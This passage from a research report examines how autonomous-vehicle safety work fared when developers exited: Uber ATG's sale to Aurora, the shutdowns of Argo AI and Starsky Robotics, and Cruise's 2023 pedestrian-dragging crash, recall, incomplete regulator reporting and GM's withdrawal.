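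In *Tenacity and Grit*, Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, described what the company thought it was getting from ATG (Urmson, 2020). He began with ATG's safety work, including its experienced safety team and published framework. He then listed tools for searching the logs of past drives and replaying what the software had done, a fourth generation of sensors and computers, a reworked mapping process, and a recent rewrite of the whole software platform. An announcement of this kind is bound to present the purchase favourably, but it does suggest that the records and many of the people who could interpret them were moving to Aurora together.

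Urmson did not mention the specific changes Uber made to its safety programme after the Tempe crash. Aurora also planned to launch a freight product before ride-hailing. A safety organisation's habits transfer easily from city cars to motorway trucks, but a rule for handling a jaywalker at 25 mph may transfer less well.

### The safety chief and recommendation H-19-52

Nat Beuse's career is the clearest link between Uber and Aurora. He had run vehicle safety research at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, before joining Uber, as Automotive Fleet's *Ex-NHTSA Official Joins Uber's Autonomous Vehicle Team* (2019) reported a year after the crash. He led ATG's safety team, went to Aurora with the sale and led safety there too, becoming its first chief safety officer in 2023. He still held that post in October 2025, when Humanetics' *Nat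 Beuse Speaker for 2025 North American Safety Summit* (2025) credited him with a primary role in launching Aurora's driverless trucks.

He took his methods with him. In March 2021, Aurora (2021) wrote that it was "building on ATG's impressive groundwork" in its own safety management system. Aurora's *Self Driving and SMS* (2021) describes this system, in which any employee can file a safety concern without fear of retaliation, staff can see the reports and their status on the company's intranet, and a review board of senior people from different departments meets regularly to deal with active problems. ATG had introduced a similar reporting scheme after the crash.

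Aurora also appointed an outside safety advisory board, and in August 2021 it published its own safety case framework. Beuse (2022), in *Testimony of Nat Beuse*, told a congressional subcommittee that Aurora was the only self-driving company then operating to have made one public. ATG had published one first but no longer existed. It is reasonable to see a good deal of continuity between the two safety programmes, since the same person was in charge and Aurora acknowledged ATG's influence. The similarities alone do not prove that Aurora's programme came from ATG's, because Aurora had safety engineers before the purchase and other companies were also borrowing from aviation.

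Uber sold ATG when, by its own timetable, the safety management system still needed two or three years of work. The NTSB nevertheless closed recommendation H-19-52 with the grade "Exceeds Recommended Action". In an interview published by Aurora (2021), the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that only five other highway recommendations had received that grade since 2010. He credited ATG with learning from its mistakes, setting up the system and promoting such systems across the industry. Aurora owned ATG by then, but the NTSB had awarded the grade itself. The grade applied to how ATG managed safety, not to how well its software drove.

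NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* dates the closure to 26 April 2024, but the NTSB must have closed the recommendation by 17 June 2021, when the interview appeared on the company's blog. The interview describes the closure as recent, and in it the NTSB's chairman explains the reasons for it. The simplest explanation is an error in the year, since 26 April 2021 would fit the interview well, but this is a guess. If it is right, the closure came about three months after Beuse moved to Aurora, and most of the work that earned the grade was probably done under Uber.

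The NTSB had also made recommendations meant to cover developers it had not investigated. In H-19-47, it asked NHTSA to require every company testing self-driving vehicles on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment. In H-19-48, it asked NHTSA to evaluate those assessments and decide whether the safeguards were adequate. At the time, the assessments were voluntary and no one evaluated them. Sixteen developers had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. The NTSB's page lists no closing date for either recommendation and still describes the assessments as voluntary, unevaluated and often lacking meaningful information.

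### A lesson that needed a buyer

Uber's exit supports the argument for "ship, learn, fix" more than most exits could. Uber had rich backers and full control of its cars, and it made the urgent repairs two years before it left. The slower reform survived because another company was building the same kind of product and wanted the people who knew how to do it, and Uber paid that company to take them.

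None of this was part of a safety plan, and nobody had arranged for a successor when Uber put its cars on the road in Tempe. The sale depended on the price and usefulness of the unit as a whole. If Aurora had wanted only the mapping tools, or Uber had shut the unit down, the safety department would have broken up. Two other self-driving companies, Argo AI and Starsky Robotics, found no buyer for their whole programmes.

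Some of what came out of the Tempe crash would have outlasted the unit anyway. The NTSB's report is public and detailed enough for a rival's engineers to check their own software against it. ATG had helped an industry consortium write five sets of best practices, and *Developing a Safety Management System for the Automated Vehicle Industry*, by Wichner, Wishart and colleagues, describes such systems being developed and deployed across the sector. In December 2025, Uber published safety guidelines for the outside companies whose self-driving vehicles carry its customers (Uber, 2025).

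However, public lessons help only if developers choose to apply them, and the rule that would have required them to do so stalled. The best-documented improvement after Herzberg's death therefore took place inside one organisation and moved with its staff. A mandatory assessment would have applied the lesson to every developer before the next test car went out, whoever bought ATG.

### Aurora's trucks, and the next possible exit

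Aurora has since put driverless trucks on public roads. By late 2025 it had five, which had driven more than 100,000 driverless miles, and it had opened a second route, 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso in Texas, Trucking Dive reported. In July 2026 it launched a second generation of trucks. Roush, which fits the equipment, aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, put the total distance driven at 440,000 miles as of June, far short of the 275 million miles that RAND estimated would be needed to establish a fatality rate.

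What Aurora took over from Uber's unit now depends on Aurora's finances. Aurora lost $270 million on revenue of $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Chinese financial news report, 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026). Its operations used $225 million in cash that quarter, and it held nearly $1.2 billion in cash and short-term investments. At that rate, the money would last a little over five quarters without new revenue or investment.

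Aurora also plans to change who owns the trucks. It now controls and insures the vehicles in its service, much as Uber controlled its test cars, so it could take them all off the road if it had to close. From 2027 it intends to move customers gradually to a subscription, under which they buy and manage the trucks and Aurora supplies the automated driver. Hirschbach Motor Lines, a freight carrier, plans to add 500 Aurora-equipped trucks in 2027 and 2028. If Aurora failed after that, its customers would still have the trucks. Terms that Uber never had to write for its test fleet would determine whether the trucks could keep driving themselves without Aurora and, if so, who would repair the software.

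## Argo AI and Starsky Robotics: safety work that ended with the funding

Argo AI and Starsky Robotics also tested self-driving vehicles on American roads, and both closed without finding a buyer for the whole programme. Argo developed robotaxis and delivery cars with billions of dollars from Ford and Volkswagen, while Starsky developed trucks with about $20 million of venture capital. Like Uber, both ran their own test vehicles. Their safety work stopped when they closed, and others received only part of what they had learned.

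### Ford and Volkswagen stop paying for Argo

Bryan Salesky and Peter Rander founded Argo AI in late 2016. Salesky had helped start Google's self-driving project, and Rander had worked on Uber's. Ford began investing the next year and promised $1 billion over five years. In 2020 Volkswagen put in $1 billion in cash and its own self-driving unit, worth $1.6 billion, according to *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI* (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022).

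Argo was working on "Level 4" automation, in which a car drives itself within a limited area and needs no human ready to take over. In 2022 it was testing in six US cities and two German ones, according to Popular Science's *A major player in the AV space is hitting the brakes*. That August, Argo AI (2022) announced that it had recently begun driverless operations in Miami and Austin. It also delivered groceries for Walmart and carried passengers for the ride-hailing company Lyft, though still with a safety driver in the Lyft cars. In July it had closed its Washington operation and laid off 150 people, according to *Ford CEO gives insight into Argo AI’s shutdown* (Wessling, 2022).

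On 26 October 2022, Ford announced that Argo would close. Ford's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) explains that Argo had made progress, but its technology needed much more money and time before it could pay for itself, and it could not attract new investors. Ford saw better prospects in less ambitious Level 2 and Level 3 systems. A Level 2 system steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 system lets the driver look away in some conditions but may prompt them to take over. Ford looked for buyers for Argo or parts of its technology, considered using the technology itself, and concluded that Argo no longer had value as a going concern.

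Ford recorded a loss of $2.7 billion on the investment. The loss was larger than what Ford had spent, because Ford had raised the book value of its stake when Volkswagen joined. Ford had put in about $500 million in cash, after subtracting what Volkswagen paid for part of that stake. Volkswagen Group recorded a loss of €1.9 billion.

Ford could have afforded to keep funding Argo. In the *F Q3 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), its finance chief said the company had $32 billion in cash. Its chief executive, Jim Farley, said the industry had invested an estimated $100 billion or more in Level 4 and nobody had defined a profitable business at scale. Argo's money ran out because its owners preferred to spend their money elsewhere. How likely a developer is to exit therefore depends on how long its backers will wait for a return as well as on how rich they are. People familiar with the matter told Naughton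 and Raymunt that Ford's decision led Volkswagen to leave too, so having a second backer gave Argo less protection than it might seem.

### What happened to Argo's people, code and data

Argo had more than 2,000 employees in July 2022. In March 2023 Ford set up a subsidiary, Latitude AI, to develop hands-free, eyes-off driving on highways. Ford (2023) said Latitude had about 550 employees. They came from Argo, according to The Robot Report, and their specialisms included test operations, safety engineering, mapping and machine learning. So Latitude took on roughly a quarter of Argo's workforce, including some of the people who knew how Argo had tested its cars. Volkswagen said it was working to keep other Argo staff in jobs, but didn't say how many.

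Ford expected the experience to be useful. Greydon Foil, who had led Argo's work on predicting what other road users will do, gave a conference talk, listed by IEEE as *L4 to L3*, about applying lessons from Level 4 to a consumer car. Some of those lessons must carry over, since both kinds of car have to anticipate a vehicle cutting in. Others, such as how pedestrians behave at a busy junction in Miami, will be less useful on a highway.

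Argo's founders went on to start a trucking company, Stack AV, which had 150 employees and $1 billion in backing from the Japanese investor SoftBank, according to FreightWaves' *Founders of shuttered Argo AI launch autonomous trucking startup*. An analyst at the research firm Gartner said they were not starting from zero but would find it hard to catch up with established rivals. They would have had less catching up to do if Argo's whole programme had moved with them.

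Argo's code fared worse than its staff, and neither Ford nor Volkswagen carried on with the system Argo had tested. Early reports, including SiliconANGLE's *Ford- and VW-backed self-driving car startup Argo AI shutting down* (2022), said that the two carmakers would absorb Argo's parts. But Ford assessed whether the technology had any value in isolation and concluded that fitting the components into its planned systems would cost too much. Automotive World reported that Volkswagen's commercial vehicle division turned to another partner for its self-driving system. Engineers at either company may still have reused pieces of Argo's software.

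Ford's explanation of the loss does not mention Argo's driving logs or fault records. Latitude had people who could interpret them, but it was building a different product, with different sensors and a human driver who could take over.

### The safety work Argo made public

Argo had a good reputation for safety, and some of its work addressed the failures that investigators had found at Uber. In December 2021 outside assessors examined how Argo selected, trained and supervised its test drivers. Argo said in a press release that the assessors, whom it did not name, found that its procedures met and in some cases exceeded the industry's best practices. Because the assessment covered the test drivers, it gives no evidence of how safely the software drove without them, which was the more important question once Argo began removing them.

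In the same press release, Argo announced a safety advisory council of five outsiders. One was Robert Sumwalt, the former NTSB chairman, who praised Argo's openness, writing, "No question is off limits". Koopman thought the council could help but asked what its role would be, according to Transport Topics' *Pennsylvania Experts, Lawmakers Ponder AV Safety Regulations*. Ford announced Argo's closure 12 weeks after Argo announced the council.

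Accounts of Argo's accident record conflict. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2022) wrote that no Argo car had been in an accident since 2018, when a truck ran a red light and hit one. TechPlugged's *Argo AI has assembled a team of independent experts* counted ten collisions in the reports that developers file with NHTSA. The newspaper may have left out minor collisions or not checked the federal reports. The count of ten is hard to interpret without knowing how many miles the cars drove and who was at fault.

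The regulator keeps the federal reports whether or not the developer survives, which is an advantage over everything else Argo recorded. But the reports cover collisions, and much of what developers learn from testing comes from cases where a supervisor took over in time or the software made a mistake that happened to hurt nobody.

Edward Niedermeyer, author of a book about Tesla, thought that Argo's closure was a bad signal to the industry. "They did things the right way and were kind of punished for it," he said in Streetsblog USA's *Why the Argo Shut Down Is a Bad Sign For America’s AV Future* (2022). He accused Tesla of misleading buyers about its "Full Self-Driving" feature, which it was still selling. But he explained Argo's closure more by its business than by its caution. Its cars carried expensive sensors and worked only in limited areas, so they suited shared fleets, which might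 reduce how many cars Ford and Volkswagen could sell. Waymo worked on the same kind of automation and stayed in business with a more patient owner.

### Starsky's bet on safety engineering

Starsky wanted to take drivers out of trucks without waiting for software that could handle every situation. Its trucks would drive themselves on highways while a person in an office monitored them, and that person would steer them remotely for the first and last miles. The company fitted three trucks with the equipment. In 2019, according to Gizmodo Australia, one of them drove nine miles on a Florida highway with nobody inside. SlashGear's *Driverless truck startup Starsky Robotics folds* described this as a first for a live public highway.

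In March 2020, Starsky's co-founder and chief executive, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, announced the closure in an essay. He wrote that the company had worked almost entirely on safety engineering from September 2017 to June 2019, documenting how the system could fail and then fixing the failures. Meanwhile, competitors were adding features such as changing lanes and driving on city streets. He wrote that these features impressed investors, even though making a feature statistically reliable took 10 to 1,000 times as much work as making it work sometimes.

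FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky’s failure* quotes the account by Starsky's founder of trying to draw attention to the company's safety work. In December 2018 Starsky published a voluntary safety self-assessment, the kind of document that the NTSB later wanted to make compulsory. The company offered it to a journalist who, he wrote, mostly covered the remote driving instead. Investors could not see the safety work either. "Investors expect founders to lie to them", he wrote, and he asked how they could believe that the Florida run had carried only a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident.

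That number shows how hard the work was to judge. If it refers to the whole nine-mile run, it amounts to one fatal accident in nine million miles. The human fatality rate behind RAND's estimates is about one death in 92 million miles, so on that reading the demonstration was roughly ten times as dangerous per mile as ordinary driving. The risk was still tiny for a single trip, and Seltz-Axmacher may have meant the figure as an upper limit. But a regular freight service would have needed a much lower figure, and an investor with no safety training would have struggled to recognize that.

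### Why nobody funded Starsky

Starsky was about to raise $20 million in November 2019 when the deal collapsed (Crowe, 2020, *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown*). An investor had pulled out at the last minute, according to FreightWaves' *Mass layoffs reported after Starsky Robotics fails to find buyer, investors*. The company furloughed most of its staff and looked for a buyer, but its money ran out at the end of January 2020.

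Seltz-Axmacher has an obvious interest in blaming the failure on investors who could not appreciate safety rather than on a weak business. But he did not invent the emphasis on safety afterwards. *Making Autonomous Trucking Safe*, which the company published on HackerNoon while it was still developing its trucks, argued that Starsky could not put off thinking about safety and described its use of ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics.

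It is unclear whether the emphasis caused the failure. FreightWaves' *Starsky Robotics ends remote truck experiment, shuts down operations* reports that Seltz-Axmacher himself blamed timing more. Investors had become disillusioned with self-driving vehicles, disappointing IPOs had made them wary of technology companies, and trucking had been in recession for about 18 months.

Investors also disliked Starsky's plan to operate its own trucks, which meant buying expensive equipment and earning a thin margin on each load. Layoffs.fyi's *Starsky Robotics reportedly shutting down, lays off majority of staff* (2020) gave this as the reason the funding round collapsed. Paul Schlegel, who ran the trucking operation, likewise said in Overdrive's *‘Venture capital is a little fickle’* that investors wanted to pay for engineers and sell the resulting idea, without owning a haulage firm. Schlegel said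 the trucking side was close to making money, although the company had told its drivers in December that it was running at a loss.

The response of possible buyers also counts against the safety explanation. An internal memo from December 2019 listed Embark, Cruise, Tesla, Nikola and Amazon as interested in buying Starsky. None of them bought it, though several employed engineers who could have judged its safety work far better than a venture capitalist could. They may have expected to hire the staff or buy the patents more cheaply after Starsky closed. Still, even companies able to judge the work evidently did not think it was worth the price of the company.

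Safety work probably did not cause Starsky's failure by itself, but it also did little to save the company when other things went wrong. Starsky spent nearly two years on it while competitors worked on features they could show to investors. TuSimple, a rival truck developer, had raised about $298 million by then. Argo's experience suggests that outside approval would not have solved the problem, since Argo had a favourable assessment and a council of former regulators and still found no new investors.

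### Whether safety declines before the money runs out

Starsky's account suggests how a shortage of money could weaken safety well before a company closes. If the next round of funding depends on an impressive demonstration, managers have a reason to move engineers from finding faults to adding features. Koopman warned Congress about the same pressure on struggling companies with deployment milestones to meet. Neither Starsky nor Argo is known to have given in to it. Schlegel said that Starsky got every driver home and secured its equipment before parking the trucks, and Argo set up its safety council just after laying off staff. But outsiders had few ways of noticing a decline in safety work, so these cases are weak evidence either way.

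Older industries have better data. Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) compared the profitability and accident rates of 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Less profitable airlines had more accidents and other safety incidents, and the pattern was strongest among smaller carriers. Devra Golbe's earlier *Safety and Profits in the Airline Industry* (1986) found no significant relationship. Serious airline accidents are so rare that a few crashes can change the result, which may be why the two studies differ.

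In *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?*, Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios (2013) used two everyday events, late flights and mishandled baggage, to measure the quality of airlines' service. Service was worse when airlines were in financial distress but improved once they had entered bankruptcy. One plausible reason is that Chapter 11, the part of US bankruptcy law under which companies reorganise or sell their assets under court supervision, suspends most payments on old debts, which frees money for operations. If the same holds for safety, the riskiest period may come before a company files for bankruptcy, when it still has to pay its creditors and no court is supervising it. Baggage handling is only a rough guide to safety, because an airline may protect its maintenance budget while it cuts baggage staff.

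Cause and effect are hard to separate in such studies, since accidents also cost money. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, addressed this by studying changes in companies' cash that had little to do with their safety records. Injury rates at US workplaces rose when companies lost cash and fell when they gained it, and were higher at companies with more debt. Of the four studies, this is the best evidence that a shortage of money itself reduces safety, though the people hurt were employees, not customers or bystanders.

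Omesh Kini, Jaideep Shenoy and Venkat Subramaniam (2017) came closest to the question of faulty products in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*. Companies with more debt, or a greater risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall products, and their recalls tended to be more serious. Recall counts include only faults that somebody found and acted on, so if companies short of cash put off recalls, the true difference in product quality would be larger than the one measured.

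Later research suggests that debt is not always bad for safety. In *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2021) found that injury rates fell substantially after private equity firms bought listed US companies, even though such purchases usually load a company with debt. The new owners may have improved how the workplaces ran or relieved managers of pressure to meet quarterly forecasts. In *Perils and Profits*, a study of US airlines, Madsen (2013) found that accidents and incidents were most likely when an airline was close to its profit target. An airline that has almost reached its target can get there by cutting corners, which may gain little for one that is well short.

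Madsen's result may apply to start-ups better than the simpler claim that poor companies are dangerous. Most self-driving developers lose money every year, so their profit margins are a weak measure of the pressure on them. That pressure depends more on how many months of cash they have left and what they must demonstrate to raise more. It may be greatest when a company believes that one successful demonstration will secure the next round.

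Other differences make it harder to apply these studies to software. An airline must spend on maintenance continually, and a cut can affect its service within months. A software company can dismiss its testers and see no effect until the next major update or a change in the conditions of use. Airlines must also meet detailed safety rules even when they are losing money, whereas self-driving developers have had much more freedom. That could make the effect of financial strain larger in software than in aviation, but none of these studies measured it in software.

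Start-ups can also close quickly, without a long decline. Starsky ran out of cash less than three months after losing its investor. In the earlier worked example, where repairs take 12 months on average, a developer with all its engineers still at work would have about a one-in-five chance of fixing an open fault in that time, and Starsky had furloughed most of its staff. But it had also reduced its trucking operation that autumn, and driving fewer miles exposes fewer people to any remaining faults. Financial trouble can therefore lower the total harm from a test fleet even while making each mile more dangerous.

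### What a closed test programme leaves behind

After Argo and Starsky closed, none of their vehicles stayed on the road running unrepaired software, so the residual life in the model was zero.

But the main reason for exposing the public to a test vehicle is to learn how to build a safer one. People in Argo's eight test cities, and other drivers on Starsky's stretch of Florida highway, bore a small risk for that purpose. Some of what the companies learned remained available after they closed. Starsky's self-assessment was public, Latitude hired Argo safety engineers, and Argo's founders took their experience into trucking. Uber's unit kept more of what it had learned because it moved to Aurora as a working organisation.

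A full record of failures would have been the most useful thing for other developers to receive. It would have listed the situations the software handled badly, the repairs that did not work, and the designs the engineers tried and abandoned. Without that record, another company may have to discover the same faults on public roads, exposing a second group of people to the same risk.

Publishing it would have required staff time and legal advice, which the closing company was short of, and might have given away something a buyer would pay for. Crowe reported that after the shutdown, Seltz-Axmacher was still trying to sell Starsky's assets, including patents on operating unmanned vehicles. A patent can be worth buying because it lets its owner exclude competitors. A list of the ways a truck had failed would have been harder to sell, though it would have done more for safety.

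## Cruise: a recall, an incomplete report and a closed robotaxi service

Cruise got further than Argo or Starsky. From June 2022 it charged passengers in San Francisco for rides in driverless cars. In October 2023 one of these cars seriously injured a pedestrian, and within a month Cruise had found the fault and written a software fix. But Cruise never resumed driverless service with the fix, because its owner, General Motors (GM), stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

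### How the car came to drag a pedestrian

Cruise (2024) published two investigations that it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined Cruise's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the car's behaviour using its video and sensor logs.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a red light at Fifth and Market Streets. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and then threw her into the Cruise car's path.

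Cruise's software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would enter the car's path, and did not account for what might happen if they hit each other. She landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Exponent calculated that the software had to command the brakes by that moment to avoid her. It did so about half a second later, and the car slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before the impact. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too.

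After a collision, the software's response depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. It could make an emergency stop or pull over to the outermost lane to get a damaged car out of traffic. The software located this impact using the last tracked position of the object the car had hit. The woman was lying so low that the car's laser sensors detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, which called for pulling over.

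The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It was already in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move, but its digital map mislabelled the edge of that lane. It set off again with the woman underneath, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet. It stopped again only because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. The software never classified or tracked her after the impact.

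Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact of some kind and would not have driven on without investigating. The human and the software would score equally here in a count of collisions, although the software did far worse after the impact.

### What Cruise left out

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to Quinn Emanuel. An engineer had described it in the company's chat at 3:45 a.m., and employees discussed it at two large meetings before staff began briefing officials. The staff planned to play a 45-second video and answer questions, but not to bring up the dragging themselves.

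At the NHTSA briefing, the internet connection faltered. The presenter paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, later said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise staff present remembered showing the full version, and an examination of the presenter's computer could not establish which version was shown. That afternoon, city fire, police and transport officials watched the video over a working connection. They asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and Cruise confirmed that it had.

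NHTSA received the full video the same day. The agency also requires a written account of what happened before, during and after a crash, and Cruise's account omitted the dragging. Cruise had left these reports largely to a paralegal, who said he had not known about the dragging. About a week later, Cruise filed a second report saying there were no updates. It added the dragging on 3 November, after GM urged it to. By then, NHTSA had discovered the omission by watching the video.

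The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October and accused the company of failing to disclose the second movement. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence so far did not establish an intention to mislead them. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith cautioned in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (2024) that the law firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and that its report leaves out GM's internal discussions. Ten months after the law firm's report, Cruise admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Quinn Emanuel's finding was mostly about the briefings and the charge was about Cruise's written report, so they do not directly contradict each other, but the admission makes it harder to fully accept that Cruise did not intend to mislead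 regulators.

Cruise learned of the fault within hours, whereas regulators learned of it when Cruise's video happened to play properly or when they watched their own copy. This complicates the argument about learning by deployment, because a developer that tests on public roads usually holds the only full recording of what went wrong. Outsiders can judge its repairs only if it is candid about the faults.

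### The repairs, in order

Uber parked its test cars the day after the crash in Tempe, but Cruise kept its driverless fleet running for more than three weeks after its own, although it had to stop in California when the DMV suspended its permit. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), its engineers spent that time searching past driving data and running simulations to find out how often the fault might recur, and finished on 23 October. Three days later Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, and paused the whole driverless fleet.

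Cruise had driven a little over five million miles. By its own estimate, it should have had between 0.05 and 0.5 such collisions over that distance. Either it was unlucky or the fault was more common than it thought, and one crash is not enough to tell which. The estimate also implies that a fleet driving 100 million miles a year would have had between one and ten of these collisions annually. Cruise planned to expand to more than a dozen cities, so finding the fault at five million miles may have spared other people the same injury.

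Cruise filed the recall on 2 November, covering 950 units of its driverless software. The update changed the part of the software that detects collisions and chooses the response, and Cruise reported that a car with the update would have stayed still after the 2 October impact. Cruise had already installed it on its supervised test cars and committed to installing it on the driverless ones before they went back into service. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023) required eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones, over about five years.

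*Cruise Llc*, a third-party copy of the federal recall data from March 2025, gives a completion rate of 24.84%, or 236 of 950 units. If that figure is right, about three-quarters of the recalled units never received the update. That would be consistent with Cruise's commitment, since the driverless cars never went back into service.

The company then also stopped supervised and manual driving. Its chief executive resigned, and it dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise created the post of chief safety officer and accepted all of Quinn Emanuel's recommendations. One was that a regulatory lawyer and either a safety chief or a senior engineer should approve every accident report, a job Cruise had previously given to the paralegal.

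Cruise returned to the road in stages in 2024. *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development* (Wessling, 2024) reports that employees first drove the cars themselves, in Phoenix from April and also in Houston and Dallas. The software then drove under human supervision in Phoenix and Dallas. Cruise was still correcting faults in August, when it recalled 1,194 units because the software could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. *Software may cause unexpected braking*, another third-party copy of federal data, lists a completion rate of 100% for that recall.

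NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed on 26 September 2024, required Cruise to pay $1.5 million for its incomplete crash reports and submit a plan for improving them within 60 days. Cruise had already reviewed its earlier reports and added missing details to four. Every 90 days it had to tell NHTSA how many vehicles it was running, how far they had driven in each zip code and whether anyone was at the wheel. It also had to report software updates and traffic violations, and set out which safety benchmarks it would have to meet before expanding and which would make it cut back. Officials would meet the company every quarter, with GM present. The order was to last two years, and NHTSA could extend it by a year.

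The benchmarks were the most useful part, because they would have let the regulator track whether the repaired system was becoming fit to drive without supervision. If the order took effect on the day NHTSA signed it, the first report on the benchmarks was due around 25 December 2024, two weeks after GM ended the programme.

In November 2024 Cruise settled the criminal charge through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors put a charge on hold while the company meets conditions. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000, cooperate with government investigations, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year for three years, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. California's utilities commission, which also regulates robotaxi services, had fined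 it $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. The three penalties came to about $2.1 million. Cruise also settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, according to Bloomberg. GM spent far more than either amount on keeping Cruise going without a driverless service.

### GM's decision, and whether the crash caused it

In June 2023, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, repeated a forecast that Cruise could bring in $50 billion of revenue a year by 2030, according to Insurance Journal (2023). On 10 December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would no longer fund the robotaxi work. It cited the time and money needed to expand the service and growing competition, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year. GM had spent over $10 billion on Cruise since buying it in 2016.

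The announcement did not mention the crash. Mathews (2024), in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise*, judged that Cruise "never quite recovered" from it. Cruise cost GM $1.3 billion in 2024 and earned little, while its main competitor, Waymo, was expanding into new cities. Cruise's revenue had stopped in its home city when it lost its permit, and elsewhere during the pause that followed. GM's two stated reasons, the further spending required and the strength of the competition, had both become more pressing while Cruise was off the road.

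Other evidence suggests that GM might have left anyway. Cruise lost $3.48 billion in 2023, and its driverless service was running for most of that year. Ford and Volkswagen had given up on Argo for similar reasons without any comparable accident. Richard Bishop, a consultant on the robotaxi industry, told Mathews that Cruise could have built a large fleet but that profits were "way out there with a lot of uncertainty". GM also put another $850 million into Cruise in June 2024, eight months after the crash, which it would be unlikely to have done if the crash alone had made it leave.

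The crash probably brought forward an exit that was already fairly likely, and Cruise's conduct afterwards may have done more damage than the fault itself. Cruise repaired the software in a month but still had no driverless service more than 13 months after the pause, having spent much of that time replacing managers and regaining regulators' trust. Quinn Emanuel called the DMV's suspension a "self-inflicted wound". A franker report on 3 October would not have made Cruise profitable, but Cruise might then have had a running service, with some months of driving on corrected software, when GM decided its future in 2024.

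### An investigation that ended with the service

NHTSA had opened investigation PE23-018 on 16 October 2023 into whether Cruise's cars were exercising "appropriate caution around pedestrians". It covered four incidents, including two that people had described in online posts about Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks. The investigation was therefore broader than the recall, which addressed a fault in how the cars behaved after a collision.

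According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation on 14 January 2025, the agency reviewed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified as relevant to how its software avoided pedestrians or behaved after a collision. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, and five were collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries. In all five collisions, the car had tried to avoid the person. Cruise had earlier described the October crash as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. The two injury counts may cover different periods or kinds of driving.

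NHTSA closed the case because the recall was meant to correct the cars' behaviour after a collision, and because Cruise had since ceased operations, so no version of its software was in use on public roads. The agency reserved the right to act if new circumstances warranted it. It made no finding on whether the cars had driven cautiously enough around pedestrians.

That was a sensible use of investigators' time, since a parked fleet endangers nobody. But the closure cannot count as official approval of the repaired system, because the first ground for it covers only part of the original question and the second removes the hazard without answering the rest. If GM or a buyer put the same software back on the road, NHTSA would have to consider again whether it drove cautiously enough.

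### Who inherited the duties, the cars and the data

Cruise's obligations continued after the robotaxis stopped. The consent order binds Cruise, its parents and its successors, and has no clause ending it if the company closes. Only a written agreement signed by all parties could amend it. GM had also committed to helping Cruise carry it out. The order's base term ran until late September 2026, with a final report due about three months earlier. The three-year prosecution agreement runs until November 2027, and prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms.

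So a solvent owner was still responsible for the legal duties, whereas customers of a bankrupt carmaker may have no such owner when a recall is due. But most of the consent order requires reports on cars in use. With no cars running, a quarterly report on mileage, software updates and traffic violations would contain almost nothing. The final report was supposed to assess how safely the software had performed during the order's term. Unless GM put the software back on the road, that assessment could draw on less than four months of driving, none of it driverless.

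GM could withdraw Cruise's cars without tracing any customers. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) states that Cruise or GM owned every car and that Cruise had never offered them for sale to third parties.

GM also kept control of what Cruise had learned. It already owned about 90% of the company, had agreements to raise its stake to more than 97% and planned to buy the rest, which would give it the code and the driving records. It also planned to merge Cruise's engineers with its own, although on the day of the announcement the companies had not decided how many would move. The combined group was to build on Super Cruise, GM's driver-assistance system, which steers while the driver watches the road. Drivers were then using Super Cruise for more than 10 million miles a month, about twice what Cruise's cars had driven in total by the time of the crash.

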